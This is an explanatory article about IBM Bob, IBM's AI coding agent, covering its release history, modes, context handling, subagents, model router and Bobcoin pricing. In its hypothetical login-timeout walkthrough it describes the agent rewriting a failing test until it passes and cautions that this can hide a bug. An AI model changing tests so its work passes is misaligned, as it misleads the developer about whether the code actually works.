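# IBM Bob, IBM's AI coding agent

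## What is IBM Bob, and when did it come out?

IBM Bob is an AI coding agent for writing, testing and reviewing software and for updating old systems. IBM sells it mainly to companies. IBM's own developers began using it in 2025, and it went on general sale on 28 April 2026. Developers can run it inside a code editor, in a terminal or from an automated script. Most public information about Bob comes from IBM's press releases, blog posts, documentation and product pages. A few trade journalists and industry analysts have also reported on it, partly from IBM's briefings.

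### What a coding agent does

A coding agent is a program in which a language model works on a software task by reading files, editing code and running commands in a loop. To fix a failing test, for example, the model requests the test and then the function it checks, writes a change, and requests a new run of the test. If the test fails again, the model reads the error message and tries another change. The model only produces text, so it sends these requests, known as tool calls, to a surrounding program called the harness, which opens the files, runs the commands and returns the results.

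Older AI tools leave more of this work to the programmer. Code completion suggests the next few words or lines as a developer types, and the developer accepts or ignores them. A chat assistant can write a whole function on request, but the developer then has to paste it into the project, run it, and report any error message back. An agent does the pasting and running itself, which is where any time savings should come from. Companies care what an agent may do unsupervised for the same reason, since a program that can run commands can delete things. Bob also does the older jobs. IBM (2026) said in the press release announcing general sale that Bob includes a model for predicting a developer's next edit, and Bob's Ask setting answers questions about code without changing it.

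An agent's context window is the amount of text its model can take into account at once, measured in tokens (short pieces of words). The window partly determines how much the agent can do in one stretch, because files, search results and error messages all take up space in it. Bob's window grew from 200,000 to 270,000 tokens in June 2026, according to *Bob V2*, IBM's blog post on the product's second version. A large company's code can be far longer than that, so Bob has to be selective about what it reads.

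Programmers need some information that is kept outside the code, in bug trackers, design documents and databases. Bob reaches these through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting AI models to outside tools and data. In an example from IBM's *Bob Shell v2 leads this month's release* (2026), a developer authorizes a connection to a project-management service, adds an issue from it to the conversation, and has Bob inspect the relevant code.

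IBM's marketing emphasizes modernization, which means updating an old program's language, version, framework or structure while keeping its behavior. Examples include moving a Java application to a newer release of Java and reworking a mainframe program whose original programmers retired long ago. IBM has a stake in this work because banks, insurers and governments run decades-old software on its machines. The size of the market is unclear. In the April release, IBM put modernization at 60–80% of development budgets, but the footnote links to a web page about maintenance as a share of IT budgets, which is a different and broader measure.

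### What IBM sells

IBM calls Bob an "AI SDLC partner" in its documentation. SDLC stands for software development lifecycle, which runs from planning through coding, testing and deployment to maintenance. In the April release, IBM claimed that Bob covers the whole lifecycle, from discovery to operations. The documentation opens with narrower goals: turning plain-language requests into code, cleaning up and fixing existing code, writing documentation, and answering questions about a codebase.

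The editor version is Bob IDE. An IDE, or integrated development environment, is an editor with built-in tools for running and debugging code. IT Jungle's *Big Blue Ships Bob 2.0 And Premium Package For IBM i* (2026) describes Bob IDE as an extension for VS Code, Microsoft's code editor.

Bob Shell is the terminal version, which developers use by typing commands. A developer can chat with it, or a script can give it a task and collect the result unattended, for instance as a step in the automated pipeline that builds and tests a company's software. Since August 2026, the editor and the terminal have shared a task history, so a developer can start a job in one and resume it in the other. At the end of that month, IBM added support for the Agent Client Protocol, a standard that lets developers who prefer a different editor run Bob directly in IntelliJ, Neovim or Zed (IBM, 2026).

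According to IBM's product page, Bob's enterprise plan lets a company manage its team members, pool their usage and limit how much each team or person can use. Either IBM or the customer can host the service. IBM also sells four add-ons, called Premium Packages, which each give Bob workflows and knowledge for one kind of work: Java modernization, IBM i (IBM's operating system for midrange business servers), IBM Z mainframes and, most recently, software security.

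Companies could already buy plenty of coding agents when Bob came out. In TechTarget's *IBM Bob AI coding agent ships, HashiCorp AIOps previewed*, Jason Andersen, an analyst at Moor Insights & Strategy, said IBM had a reason to build its own because it has many "non-standard platforms and languages", which its own tool should integrate with better than a set of plugins would. He also thought Bob's specific features were not ahead of those of its many competitors.

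### From internal tool to general sale

Bob started as a tool for IBM's own staff. In its April 2026 release, IBM dated the internal launch to June 2025, with 100 developers. *Meet Bob, a productivity tool that helps developers scale for enterprise*, an earlier article by Nicoud on IBM's website, also reports 100 users but puts the start in April. Neither source explains the difference, though one date may mark a first trial and the other a formal launch. The June date comes from the later and more formal source.

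IBM presented the tool publicly as "Project Bob" in October 2025, at its TechXchange conference in Orlando. Parisi (2025) reported in *IBM Previews Its Project Bob IDE, Intros Real-Time AgentOps* that it was in private preview. It was the first IBM product to include Anthropic's Claude models under a new alliance between the two companies. In *Announcing IBM Project Bob*, Neel Sundaresan, IBM's general manager of automation and AI, invited people outside the company to join a waitlist for early access. He put the number of IBM developers then using Bob at over 6,000, while Nicoud, also writing during the preview period, put it at more than 10,000.

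IBM put Bob on general sale on 28 April 2026 as a service it hosts, with a free 30-day trial. IBM says more than 80,000 of its employees were using Bob by then.

Bob took the place of watsonx Code Assistant, IBM's earlier AI tool for programmers. TechTarget reported the change as a replacement, while IBM called Bob an evolution of its code assistants. According to TechTarget, Bob generates application code much as the older tool did, but it can also automate whole software deployments by coordinating other AI agents, connect to MCP servers, and send different tasks to different language models. IBM promised existing watsonx Code Assistant clients full support and a path to Bob, but did not give an end date for the older product.

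In May, IBM promoted Bob at Think, its conference in Boston. *AI coding tools speed the sprint from idea to working demo* (Brodsky, 2026), an article on IBM's site, reports that Arvind Krishna, IBM's chief executive, presented Bob there. The mainframe package was still in private preview then.

Version 2 followed on 24 June, eight weeks after sales began. IBM explained in its blog post that the first version's editor and terminal programs had separate foundations, which got Bob to developers quickly but forced IBM to build every improvement twice. Version 2 has a single foundation for both, though only the editor moved to it in June. IBM presented the change as an ordinary update that kept customers' settings. The update was optional at first, but according to IBM's documentation, version 1.0.3 of the editor would stop working on 30 September.

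The same blog post gives IBM's highest figure for internal use, more than 100,000 developers "onboarded". This isn't quite comparable to April's figure of 80,000, which counted employees who were using Bob, whereas an onboarded developer may only have an account. Growth from 100 people to either number in about a year is fast. But an employer can give a tool to its whole staff whenever it likes, and neither figure measures how many people use Bob on a normal working day.

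### The July 2026 announcement

On 9 July, ten weeks after Bob went on sale, IBM issued a press release about "major updates" to it. Much of the news was about two weeks old. IBM (2026) listed as new the ability to run several tool calls at once, and subagents, which are helper agents that do one self-contained job and return only a summary. Both had shipped with version 2 on 24 June. The release also promoted the Premium Packages for Java, IBM i and IBM Z, which IBM had announced on Bob's blog on 26 June. Bobalytics, a dashboard of usage and costs, was newer, and IBM mentioned new administration features and more hosting regions in a companion post. *IBM's Bob wants to move in* (Cooter, 2026) likewise describes an announcement in 2025 and an update in July.

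IBM's stated reason for the update was that the hard part of software work had moved. Companies now use AI to write large amounts of code, and somebody then has to check it. As evidence IBM cited a survey in which 85% of "DevSecOps professionals" agreed that AI had shifted the bottleneck from writing code to reviewing and validating it. (DevSecOps is the practice of handling development, security and operations together.)

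The survey is from GitLab, which sells a platform for building and releasing software and so, like IBM, has a commercial interest in the results. The Harris Poll, a polling firm, questioned 1,528 people in six countries. SecurityBrief UK reports that they were in North America, Europe and Asia-Pacific. GitLab described them as developers and technology buyers in its press release, but as "DevSecOps professionals" on the web page for *The 2026 AI Accountability Report* (2026). IBM used the second label. The difference matters a little, because someone who buys software for a company may never review code and would then be reporting an impression.

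Even the developers surveyed were giving an opinion. The 85% is the share of respondents who agreed with a statement, so it shows that the view is common but doesn't measure how many hours reviews take or how much longer they have become. Consistent with that view, 78% said that developers write and commit code faster since adopting AI tools, and 79% agreed that individual productivity had improved but the overall delivery process had not sped up at the same pace. However, most of the statements GitLab published drew between 79% and 85% agreement, which calls for some caution because people who answer surveys tend to agree with what they read.

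The survey can hardly have prompted IBM to rebuild Bob, because GitLab published it on 23 June, the day before version 2 came out, and IBM's staff had been receiving version 2's features in stages since early May. The argument also has a weakness, since an agent that writes code faster makes a review bottleneck worse unless it also helps with the checking. IBM says Bob does help, because it covers testing and review as well as writing. But GitLab's figures are about AI coding tools in general, so they do not show whether Bob reduces the time code waits for review.

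### Releases since July

When IT Jungle covered version 2 on 13 July, the new terminal program had not yet shipped. It came out on 5 August as Bob Shell version 2. It added subagents and "skills", which are reusable instructions for a team's procedures, such as a release checklist. The 31 August release added support for other editors and more controls for administrators. On 24 September, IBM raised the usage allowance in its individual plans at no extra charge.

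IBM next released a self-hosted version for customers whose code may not leave their own systems. Mishra and Sundaresan (2026) announced its general availability on 30 September in *IBM Bob expands to self-hosted environments for sensitive and mission-critical enterprise software*, and IBM (2026) issued a press release the next day. Sundaresan's preview announcement of October 2025 had already listed deployment in a customer's own cloud among Bob's capabilities, but when Bob went on general sale in April, IBM described on-premises use only as a future target.

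The newest additions date from TechXchange 2026, which the analyst firm RedMonk (2026) listed for 26–29 October in Atlanta. Markus Eisele, who works on developer strategy at IBM, described them in RedMonk's *IBM Bob 2.0 Explained* (2026), an interview that IBM sponsored. They include the security package, Bob Bazaar and Bob Desktop. Bob Bazaar is a marketplace of vetted skills, plugins and connections, which should spare users from installing unknown MCP servers from the internet. Bob Desktop differs most from the original product, as it does not look like a code editor and is meant for office workers who do not program. Eisele described the aim as "pivoting Bob out of just being a developer tool".

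## How does Bob carry out a task?

Suppose a developer has just taken over a web application and types into Bob's chat panel, "find out how login works here and add a timeout". The change may be only a few lines, and most of the work is finding where they belong. *Hello from the Bob team*, IBM's blog post for the April launch, says that most professional programming is like this and that IBM designed Bob more for changing existing systems than for producing new code.

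### One request from start to finish

Bob sends the language model the developer's request, along with IBM's standing instructions, descriptions of the tools the model can request, and any rules the team has written for the project. The model replies with tool calls, perhaps to list the project's folders and search for the words "login" and "session". Bob runs them, adds the results to the conversation and sends the whole conversation back, because the model retains nothing between replies.

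The model then requests the files that look relevant. Suppose one file creates a session when a user logs in, and another checks that session on every page request. "Timeout" could mean logging out users who have been idle for half an hour, or giving up on login attempts when the server is slow. Ideally, the model requests clarification from the developer. If it instead assumes the first meaning, it requests an edit to the file that checks sessions, and Bob shows the proposed change as a diff, which marks the lines to be removed and added.

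Once the developer approves the edit, the model requests a test run. One old test fails because it was written for sessions that never expire. The model reads the error message, rewrites the test and requests another run, which passes. The model has nothing left to request, so it writes a short report and the loop ends. A careful developer would check the rewritten test closely, since changing a test until it passes can hide a bug. They would check the report just as closely, because it is also text generated by the model. IBM's *Context window management*, a page of Bob's documentation, advises users to check results with tests and not rely on Bob's reply.

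The developer can also send Bob instructions while it works. IBM's *Changelog* (2026) lists a message queue among version 2's additions. The queue holds anything the developer types while Bob is busy, and Bob acts on it once the current step ends. A developer who sees Bob adding the wrong kind of timeout can correct it without cancelling the task.

### Version 2's three tiers

According to IBM, version 1's separate foundations slowed down exactly the kinds of changes users were requesting. Version 2 divides the product into three tiers instead:

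- The agent runs the loop. All the reasoning and code generation happen here.
- The harness handles login, logging, usage data and the switches that turn features on or off. IBM uses the word a little more narrowly than most people do, since it counts the loop as part of the agent.
- The clients are the programs a developer sees, such as Bob IDE and Bob Shell. They have no separate copy of the agent's logic.

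An improvement to the agent should therefore reach every client. Rollback, which restores files to an earlier state, works the same way in the editor and the terminal because it is part of the agent tier. The design also makes it easier for IBM to add clients.

The benefit to IBM's own engineers is easy to believe, but there is less evidence that users get better results. IT Jungle wrote that users report more accurate answers and better self-correction in version 2, though it named no users and gave no measurements.

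### Agent, Plan and Ask

A mode sets the kind of work the model does and limits the tools it can request. Version 1 had five modes. Bob explained code in Ask, produced plans in Plan, and made changes in Code. Advanced was Code with MCP connections, and Orchestrator switched between modes during a large job. Developers therefore had to know which mode a task needed, such as Advanced for reaching a company database. Version 2 has three modes, all of which can use MCP. The table combines the tool lists in IBM's *Modes* with the mapping from old modes to new ones in Murthy's *V2 Power*, a training guide on IBM's community site.

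| Mode | Files it can edit | Can it run commands? | Subagents it can start | Version 1 modes it replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | All types | Yes | All types | Code, Advanced, Orchestrator |
| Plan | Markdown and plain text only | No | Read-only | Plan |
| Ask | None | No | Read-only | Ask |

Each mode also gives the model a role. Plan mode's instructions describe the model as an experienced and inquisitive technical leader and require it to load a planning procedure before it answers. The tool list is a firmer control than these instructions, because the model can disregard an instruction but can't edit a source file without a tool that allows it.

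IBM advises developers to begin in Ask or Plan mode when the code is unfamiliar or the change is large, reasoning that going straight to writing feels faster but lets unexamined assumptions turn into code. In the login request, a wrong guess about "timeout" in Agent mode becomes an edit to the session code and a rewritten test, while in Plan mode it is a line in a document that the developer can correct in a few seconds. IBM's tutorial *Plan and implement complex features* teaches users to check the plan for gaps and vague wording, then carry it out in a fresh conversation. This is sensible advice, but IBM's *Best practices* overstates the benefit by claiming that planning first "prevents breaking changes", since the plan itself can be wrong.

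The modes are less separate than the table suggests. IBM calls Ask mode read-only, but this applies only to the project's files. Ask can still use MCP tools, some of which can make changes elsewhere, such as closing a ticket in a bug tracker, though Bob requests approval before MCP calls by default. Bob can also switch modes by itself, and IBM gives the example of moving from Plan to Agent once a plan is ready. Plan mode's own instructions, however, have the user approve the plan and then make the switch. In August, IBM fixed a bug that made Bob switch modes unnecessarily, and in October it fixed another that left Bob without information about which mode was active.

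### Several tool calls at once

Version 1 ran tool calls one at a time, so each file read had to finish before the next could start. In version 2, the model can make several tool calls in one turn, and Bob runs them together. IBM gives the example of a task that needs five file reads and three searches. IBM says a task that took about 30 seconds in version 1 often finishes in under 10.

Suppose, for illustration, that the model needs 3 seconds to write one request, each tool takes half a second, and the final answer takes 2 seconds. Eight calls in a row then take 8 × 3.5 + 2 = 30 seconds. If the model instead writes all eight requests in one 5-second turn and the tools run side by side in half a second, the total is 5 + 0.5 + 2 = 7.5 seconds. Most of the saving comes from the model replying twice instead of nine times, since reading the files took only 4 of the original 30 seconds.

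This only works if the calls are independent. Bob can search for "login" and "session" at the same time, but the model needs the results before it can pick the right files, and it can't respond to a failing test until the test has run. By default, edits and commands also need a person's approval, and Bob shows the approval prompts one at a time. IBM's figure therefore applies best to the exploratory part of a job, and whole tasks are unlikely to finish three times faster. IBM doesn't give test conditions for the figure. Murthy repeats it in a training exercise as what users will typically see, but that isn't a second measurement.

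Version 2 also changed the format of the requests from XML, a verbose markup language, to the models' built-in format for tool calls, which takes fewer tokens. IBM doesn't say how many fewer.

### What fills the context window

Each task has its own context window of 270,000 tokens. IBM's tutorial *Create a new context window* measures what goes into it, using a demonstration booking site called Galaxium Travels. A new task with the prompt "Quickly say hi back" uses about 8,500 tokens. Tool descriptions take up 5,100 of them, IBM's instructions 1,500, and the exchange itself 590. Most of the rest is project rules and skills. Listing the project's files brings the total to 12,100 tokens, and a longer working session brings it to 28,000.

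IBM advises users to stay well below the limit. Bob resends the whole conversation with every message, so each message costs more as the conversation grows. Replies also become less reliable. On the demonstration project, IBM treats 19,400 tokens of conversation, or 7% of the window, as a reasonable point at which to start a new task. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI tools, says language models often score better on benchmarks below 200,000 tokens. Version 2's larger window lets a long job run further without interruption, but Bob may not work equally well with 270,000 tokens of material.

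When a task reaches 90% of the context window, or 243,000 tokens, Bob compacts the conversation by summarizing or deleting its older parts. Users can change this threshold. Bob keeps recent material and the standing instructions, rules and skills. IBM describes the process as lossy. For example, if the developer said early on that users of the mobile app must stay logged in, compaction may remove that requirement, and the model could then write a timeout that logs them out. Lasting requirements like this are safer in the project's rules file.

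IBM caused some of the waste itself when, in the first release of version 2, it had Bob add the repository's status to every message. This overloaded new tasks until IBM fixed it in July. Since August, Bob has saved very long tool results to disk and put only a shortened version in the conversation, with the file's location so that the model can look up the rest.

### Subagents

Bob can use a subagent to keep exploration out of the main conversation. If Bob uses one to find out how login works, the subagent starts with an empty context window and a description of the job, then searches, reads files and follows the calls between them. IBM's *Subagents* describes two types. An "explore" subagent can only read and runs on a lighter model, while a "general" subagent has all the tools and runs on the default model. The user has to approve either type before it starts.

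In a hypothetical example, tracing the login code might mean reading 25 files of 3,000 tokens each, plus 5,000 tokens of search results, for a total of 80,000 tokens. In the main conversation, that would fill about 30% of the 270,000-token window, or 40% of version 1's 200,000-token window. If a subagent does the work and returns a 1,000-token summary, the summary uses less than half a percent of the 270,000-token window.

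The subagent still has to read those 80,000 tokens, along with its own instructions and tool descriptions. It saves tokens only afterwards, because each later turn in the main conversation resends 1,000 tokens of findings instead of 80,000. Over ten more turns, that avoids resending 790,000 tokens. If the developer stops after getting an explanation of the login code, the subagent saves almost nothing.

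IBM has become more careful in its statements about the cost of subagents. In its July announcement, IBM said they help to manage cost, but in a 1 September blog post about economical use, it warned that they "do not always cost less" and that running several at once can cost more. In that post, IBM recommended subagents for heavy, isolated research and the main conversation for short jobs with sequential steps.

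A summary can also leave out something important. Suppose the application has a second login route for the mobile app, and the subagent leaves it out of the summary because the main route seemed enough to answer the question. The main agent would then add a timeout to the main route only. The risk is greater because a subagent doesn't normally see the earlier conversation, where the developer may have said that mobile users matter. Bob can pass that conversation to the subagent, but this takes up more of the context window. The developer can also open the subagent's entry in the chat and see which files it read.

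By default, Bob does the work directly, although IBM's summer publicity featured subagents prominently. It considers using a subagent only when the job is self-contained, would fill the conversation with irrelevant material, and needs more than one or two tool calls. In its release notes, IBM gives the example of one subagent planning while another implements. But each subagent reports back to the main agent, and in June IBM listed having several agents coordinate on one task among the ideas it was still exploring, without giving a date. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, also has subagents, and Willison uses its exploring subagent to explain the idea.

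### Running tasks in the background

A developer doesn't have to watch Bob make the login change. Version 2 can run several tasks at once, each with its own conversation and context window, and a panel shows which are running, finished or waiting for an answer. Bob doesn't switch the developer away from the current file when a task finishes. Since August, Bob has also been able to send a desktop notification when a task needs input.

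Running tasks simultaneously suits jobs that run for several minutes between questions. It helps less when Bob needs approval for every edit, because the developer then moves from one prompt to the next. IBM describes the tasks as having separate conversations, which doesn't mean they have separate copies of the code, so it seems prudent to keep simultaneous tasks in different parts of a project. In Murthy's exercise, for example, Bob adds a priority field to a to-do application in the background while the trainee asks about another part of the repository.

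### Bob in the terminal and in scripts

Bob Shell is useful on a remote server with no graphical editor, and for developers who already build and test from a terminal. IBM's *Installing* lists support for macOS, Windows, Linux (including on IBM mainframes), and the Unix environment of z/OS, the main operating system for those mainframes.

The command `bob chat` opens a conversation. The terminal and the editor share a task history, so IBM suggests planning a change in the editor, letting Bob begin the work, running the team's checks from the terminal, and reviewing the result in the editor.

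Scripts can run Bob with the command `bob run`, which returns either readable text or JSON, a format other programs can process. The script can set limits on the run and restrict which groups of tools Bob may use. It needs its own access key because it can't reuse a developer's interactive login, according to IBM's *Mulai Bob Shell secara non-interaktif*, an Indonesian version of the instructions.

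IBM argues for using Bob in automated pipelines because it adapts to the repository, whereas an ordinary script follows fixed steps. This adaptability is also a drawback, because a build process usually has to be repeatable, and IBM conceded in its June post on version 2 that AI is "bad at doing the same thing twice". The uses IBM mentions at launch are modest, such as summarizing a proposed change or flagging its risks, and a person reads the output before anything happens. For larger jobs that must run the same way each time, IBM offers workflows. Teams can also attach hooks, which are ordinary commands that run at set points in the loop. According to IBM's *New in Bob*, a hook can run the tests after each change, whether or not the model requests them.

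### Writing instructions inside the source file

Describing a change in chat is clumsy when the developer already knows where it should go, so Bob IDE has a feature called "literate coding". The developer turns it on, types an instruction at the relevant place in the file, such as "end the session after 30 idle minutes", and presses a key. The instruction appears in blue to set it apart from the code. Bob reads the whole file, replaces the instruction with code, and shows the change as a diff in the same place.

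According to IBM's *Literate coding*, Bob writes the new code to the file before the developer accepts it, so the developer can run the program before deciding whether to keep the code.

Literate coding is still a preview and works on one file at a time. IBM's launch post said developers could now provide context across several modules, but two paragraphs later it gave the scope as a single file. The documentation confirms the single-file limit. Literate coding would therefore suit adding a timeout that belongs entirely in the session-checking file, but not one that also needs a new setting and a warning message in other files.

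### Reviewing a change against an issue

Bob can also check code, including code it wrote. The `/review` command compares the developer's uncommitted changes with the last commit, or with another branch of the project, and lists possible problems in a panel. The developer can then ask Bob to fix them.

A second kind of review starts from an issue, a bug report or request recorded on the code-hosting service GitHub. Bob reads the issue and checks whether the changes do what it asks. For example, if the issue is titled "log out idle users" but the developer has added a timeout for slow servers, Bob should flag the mismatch, which an ordinary review might miss if the code is tidy and well tested. IBM says developers told it they hadn't realized they wanted this feature until they tried it. Since October, developers have been able to search for any issue in the repository. Before that, Bob offered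 only the issues assigned to them.

Bob can only check the code against requirements written in the issue. If nobody wrote down that mobile users must stay logged in, Bob has no such requirement to check. A language model reviewing its own work may also repeat the misreading that caused the mistake. IBM says Bob should handle the mechanical part of review so that people can concentrate on design and intent, and it doesn't present the feature as a replacement for human reviewers.

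Bob IDE checks for overly complicated functions even earlier, as the developer types. It measures each function's complexity with conventional code analysis, underlines the most complicated ones in purple, and uses the model only to suggest how to simplify them.

### Preparing a repository

Bob's results also depend on the state of the project. IBM bases its recommendations on its own experience and gives no comparative figures, but most of the recommendations follow from how the loop works.

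Fast, reliable tests matter most, because Bob uses them to check whether a change worked. IBM suggests keeping them under a minute. A five-minute suite slows every attempt, and one that fails at random can lead the model to try to fix working code. Developers should write down the build and test commands where Bob can find them, since otherwise the model has to infer them. IBM also recommends automatic style checkers and short documents, stored with the code, that explain how its parts fit together.

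AGENTS.md, the file IBM values most, describes the project's structure and conventions for an AI reader. The `/init` command has Bob scan the repository and write a first version. The file should stay short, because Bob sends it to the model with every message, and IBM has found that models do worse once a rules file passes a couple of hundred lines. Specialized procedures can go into skills, which Bob loads only when a task needs them. Connections to outside tools take up space in the model's context even when idle, so IBM advises switching off those the current job doesn't use.

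IBM also advises naming the relevant file, or even a range of lines, so that Bob doesn't have to search the repository. It finds that several short exchanges work better than one long prompt that gets 80% of the way. If Bob repeatedly misinterprets a request, IBM recommends going back to an earlier state and rewording the original request, because each further correction adds to the conversation the model has to process. For the login example, a better first request would be "log out web users after 30 idle minutes, leave the mobile app alone, and show me a plan first".

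## Which model does the work, and what does it cost?

Bob can use different language models for different parts of a job. On IBM's hosted service, a component called the model router picks the model for each task, and the developer has no say in it. The choice affects the quality of the code, and it also affects the bill, because a large model can cost many times as much per token as a small one. When RedMonk interviewed IBM's Markus Eisele about Bob, they discussed two benefits of leaving the choice to the router, which are that developers have less to think about and the work costs less.

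### The models IBM has named

IBM has named three families of general-purpose models for Bob: Anthropic's Claude, the French company Mistral's models, and IBM's own Granite. *The Rise of Multi-Model Engineering* (2026), a blog post comparing coding tools, also lists specialized models for reasoning about code, security work and predicting a developer's next edit, based on IBM's public documents at the end of July. The three general-purpose families had not changed by November, according to Mikhaleva (2026) in *Nobody Knows What CSTNM Means. IBM Bob Was Built for That File*. Mikhaleva is an independent developer advocate who got access to Bob through IBM Champions, IBM's program for outside supporters.

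These lists name model families but not versions, and "Claude" alone covers models of several sizes and prices. *The Rise of Multi-Model Engineering* pointed out that, as of July, IBM had not published the full set of models active at a given time, or explained which ones it ran itself and which it reached through another company's servers. A bank that has to account for where its source code goes would want to know both.

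### How a request reaches a model

The Bob team published a guide, *How the Bob model router works*, on 4 November 2026. According to IBM, Bob groups models into tiers and routes each task to the right model. The guide also covers how the team decides to add new models. IBM had earlier said that it matches tasks to models based on accuracy, performance, latency (the delay before a reply) and cost. Lighter models get the simpler tasks.

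Routers that use tiers generally estimate how hard a task is from the request and perhaps some of the surrounding conversation, then send the request to a model in the cheapest tier likely to manage it. Bob's router may differ in the details. For the login timeout, a light model could find every file that mentions sessions, but working out whether a timeout would also log out users of the mobile app might need a stronger one.

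The clearest published example of Bob choosing a model by type of job is the lighter model that its "explore" subagents use. This way, Bob doesn't have to estimate how difficult each search will be.

Estimating difficulty from a request alone is much harder, since a short request may require a long investigation. In *Automatic Model Routing and Why I Want a Say*, a podcast episode about routing in general, Eisele (2026) gives the example of a Java service that creates duplicate orders after a timeout. Finding the retry setting may be easy, but working out what happened after the receiving service saved the first order takes more work. A router may not be able to tell at the start which of the two a developer needs.

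SWE-Router, a research system that Eisele describes, therefore lets a cheap model take a few exploratory turns before choosing whether to continue with it or switch to a stronger one. The stronger model starts again from the original request, so the user also pays for the exploration. IBM Research designed a different kind of router before Bob existed. *An air traffic controller for LLMs* describes its method, which analyzes each query as it arrives and sends it to the model most likely to give a cost-effective response. Bob's router could plausibly have developed from this method, but that is a guess.

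Changing models in the middle of a conversation adds cost. Providers usually charge less for text that a model has recently processed and still has in a cache, but a different model has no such cache and has to process the whole conversation at full price. *The Rise of Multi-Model Engineering* notes that GitHub Copilot's router times its switches to limit this cost. As of July, IBM had not explained whether Bob could change models during a task, how it weighed quality against cost, or what it did when a model was unavailable.

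IBM also decides when to add a new model to the list. Customers can get a better model without changing how they work, but a prompt that worked well in September may work differently in October. A team that can't see which model it was using will struggle to work out why.

### Cheap steps and expensive mistakes

The argument for routing starts from the wide range of token prices. Gergely, in *The Pulse*, a newsletter for software engineers, reports that the head of engineering at a larger company wanted an "intelligent" router to pick the right model for each task. By the summer of 2026, high AI spending gave companies a reason to want one. As background to IBM's July update, ITPro's *IBM targets AI cost optimization with updates to Bob developer tool* cites Uber, which spent its annual AI budget in four months after encouraging staff to use the technology more. Gartner, a research firm,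 projected that token costs could exceed engineers' salaries by 2028 if usage kept growing at current rates.

Developers may not be especially good at choosing models either. Eisele questions his own expectations of the latest ones, citing an experiment in which 48 people compared functionally identical products, including chatbots, that researchers presented as old and new. He adds that short trials with general users can't show how much such expectations bias professional programmers. Still, a developer might leave the newest and most expensive model on all day, even for simple tasks such as renaming variables.

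But Eisele doesn't want to give up the choice entirely. He likes the convenience and the idea that cheap steps leave more of his budget for difficult ones, but he also wants to see and influence the router's decision, particularly when an investigation gets stuck. If he has to keep explaining things to the cheap model and correcting it, he can lose the saving as well as his time. He would compare models by the cost of reaching a change he can accept, which seems the right measure.

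A hypothetical example shows how much it matters to notice mistakes early. Suppose a strong model always completes a task for $0.80, while a light model costs $0.20 but sometimes fails, and the strong model then has to do the task.

- If a test catches the failure at once, a failed attempt wastes only $0.20. Trying the light model first saves money as long as it fails less than 75% of the time.
- If a developer earning $60 an hour spends ten minutes discovering the failure, it wastes another $10. The light model then has to fail less than about 6% of the time, or once in 18 tasks.

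Routing is therefore likely to work well for tasks with fast, reliable tests, but not for subtle changes to code without tests. Old business software often lacks them.

A developer who suspects that the model is why a task is stuck can't test this on hosted Bob by switching to another one. A stronger model wouldn't always help, since the task also needs the right files and tools. Mikhaleva reports that Kate Holterhoff, the RedMonk analyst who interviewed Eisele, had earlier told The Register that this arrangement is "a double edged sword". Developers can distrust a tool whose workings they can't see, Holterhoff said, but Bob also spares them "the paralysis of choice".

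### What customers have asked for

On 11 August 2026, two requests about model choice appeared on the IBM Ideas Portal, a public site where customers propose changes to IBM's products. One, *Provide model-level traceability for every IBM Bob task* (2026), asks IBM to show which model, and where relevant which version, handled each task. The requester wants this on screen and in the audit logs because a bank, insurer or hospital may have to demonstrate which model helped produce a piece of code.

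The second, IBM Ideas Portal's *Allow administrators/users to mandate a specific model* (2026), proposes letting administrators and users override the router. An organization could approve one model for writing code and another for analyzing it, or require a locally hosted model for sensitive projects. The rules could apply to the whole organization, a project, a repository or a single task, and Bob would still choose a model automatically where no rule applied.

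Both requests had the status "Submitted" in mid-August, with no reply from IBM. One person may have written both, along with a third request about costs, since all three came from an account named "Guest" on the same day and in the same format. They shouldn't count as evidence of widespread customer anger, but the two requests are still reasonable. Mikhaleva independently argued that a bank's compliance staff will ask which model processed the code.

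IBM has since met part of the second request for some customers. The self-hosted version gives companies control over their models, according to Mishra and Sundaresan. Mikhaleva reports that customers of the hosted service cannot restrict the choice of models, according to IBM's FAQ.

The request for records is harder to assess. IBM (2026) announced on 31 August that customers could stream Bob's audit events into their own security systems. Those events would be a natural place to record which model was used, but IBM's summary of the release doesn't mention model names.

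### What a Bobcoin costs

IBM charges for Bob in Bobcoins. The documentation page *Bobcoins* defines one as a standardized amount of computing resources. Bob converts the tokens a model reads or writes into Bobcoins at a rate that depends on the model and the operation. A customer who can't choose the model therefore doesn't have to follow several price lists, but also can't easily work out what a given number of tokens should have cost.

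Individual users buy a monthly plan with a fixed allowance. IT Jungle (2026) reported IBM's original terms in March, before Bob went on general sale. Those terms were less generous than the ones in IBM's *Pricing* in November. The table shows each plan's monthly price divided by its allowance.

| Plan | Monthly price | Original Bobcoins | Original price of one | Bobcoins in November | November price of one |
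|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pro | $20 | 40 | $0.50 | 50 | $0.40 |
| Pro+ | $60 | 160 | $0.38 | 180 | $0.33 |
| Ultra | $200 | 500 | $0.40 | 1,000 | $0.20 |

The September increase gave Pro users 25% more Bobcoins, Pro+ users 12.5% more and Ultra users twice as many. After the increase, a Bobcoin no longer cost slightly more on Ultra than on Pro+. IT Jungle also listed monthly support fees of $3 for Pro, $9 for Pro+ and $30 for Ultra, which raised the original price of a Pro Bobcoin to about $0.58. IBM's November price page shows no such fee beside the plans.

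The allowance resets each month, so Ultra works out to $0.20 per Bobcoin only for someone who uses all 1,000. A developer who uses 300 pays about $0.67 for each. Users who run out can turn on overage, which charges $0.50 for every extra Bobcoin up to a limit they set. They can lower the limit later, but they can't turn overage off until the month ends. At these prices, Pro with overage is cheapest up to 130 Bobcoins a month, Pro+ with overage is cheapest from 130 to 460, and Ultra is cheapest above that.

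Companies on the Enterprise plan buy packs of 1,000 Bobcoins for $500, according to IBM. That is $0.50 per Bobcoin, two and a half times Ultra's lowest price. Packs bought through the overage system cost $550. The whole company can share one pool of Bobcoins, which last a year instead of a month. Pooling helps when use is uneven. For a developer who needs fewer than 400 Bobcoins a month, packs cost less than an Ultra plan, not counting Enterprise's other charges, which IBM quotes on request.

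Premium Packages cost extra, at $20 a month for Java, $20 for security and $40 for IBM i. A developer on Pro who adds the IBM i package pays $60 a month and still has only 50 Bobcoins. IBM sells the mainframe package only to Enterprise customers on annual terms. New subscribers get the first month of the Java or IBM i package free until the end of 2026, according to IBM's product page.

### What a task uses

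There is no good figure for the cost of a typical task. The cost depends on how much text the models read and write, so a failed attempt can cost as much as a successful one. IBM tells users, "You don't spend Bobcoins on the work you get done." A hook that runs the project's tests costs nothing because it doesn't use a model.

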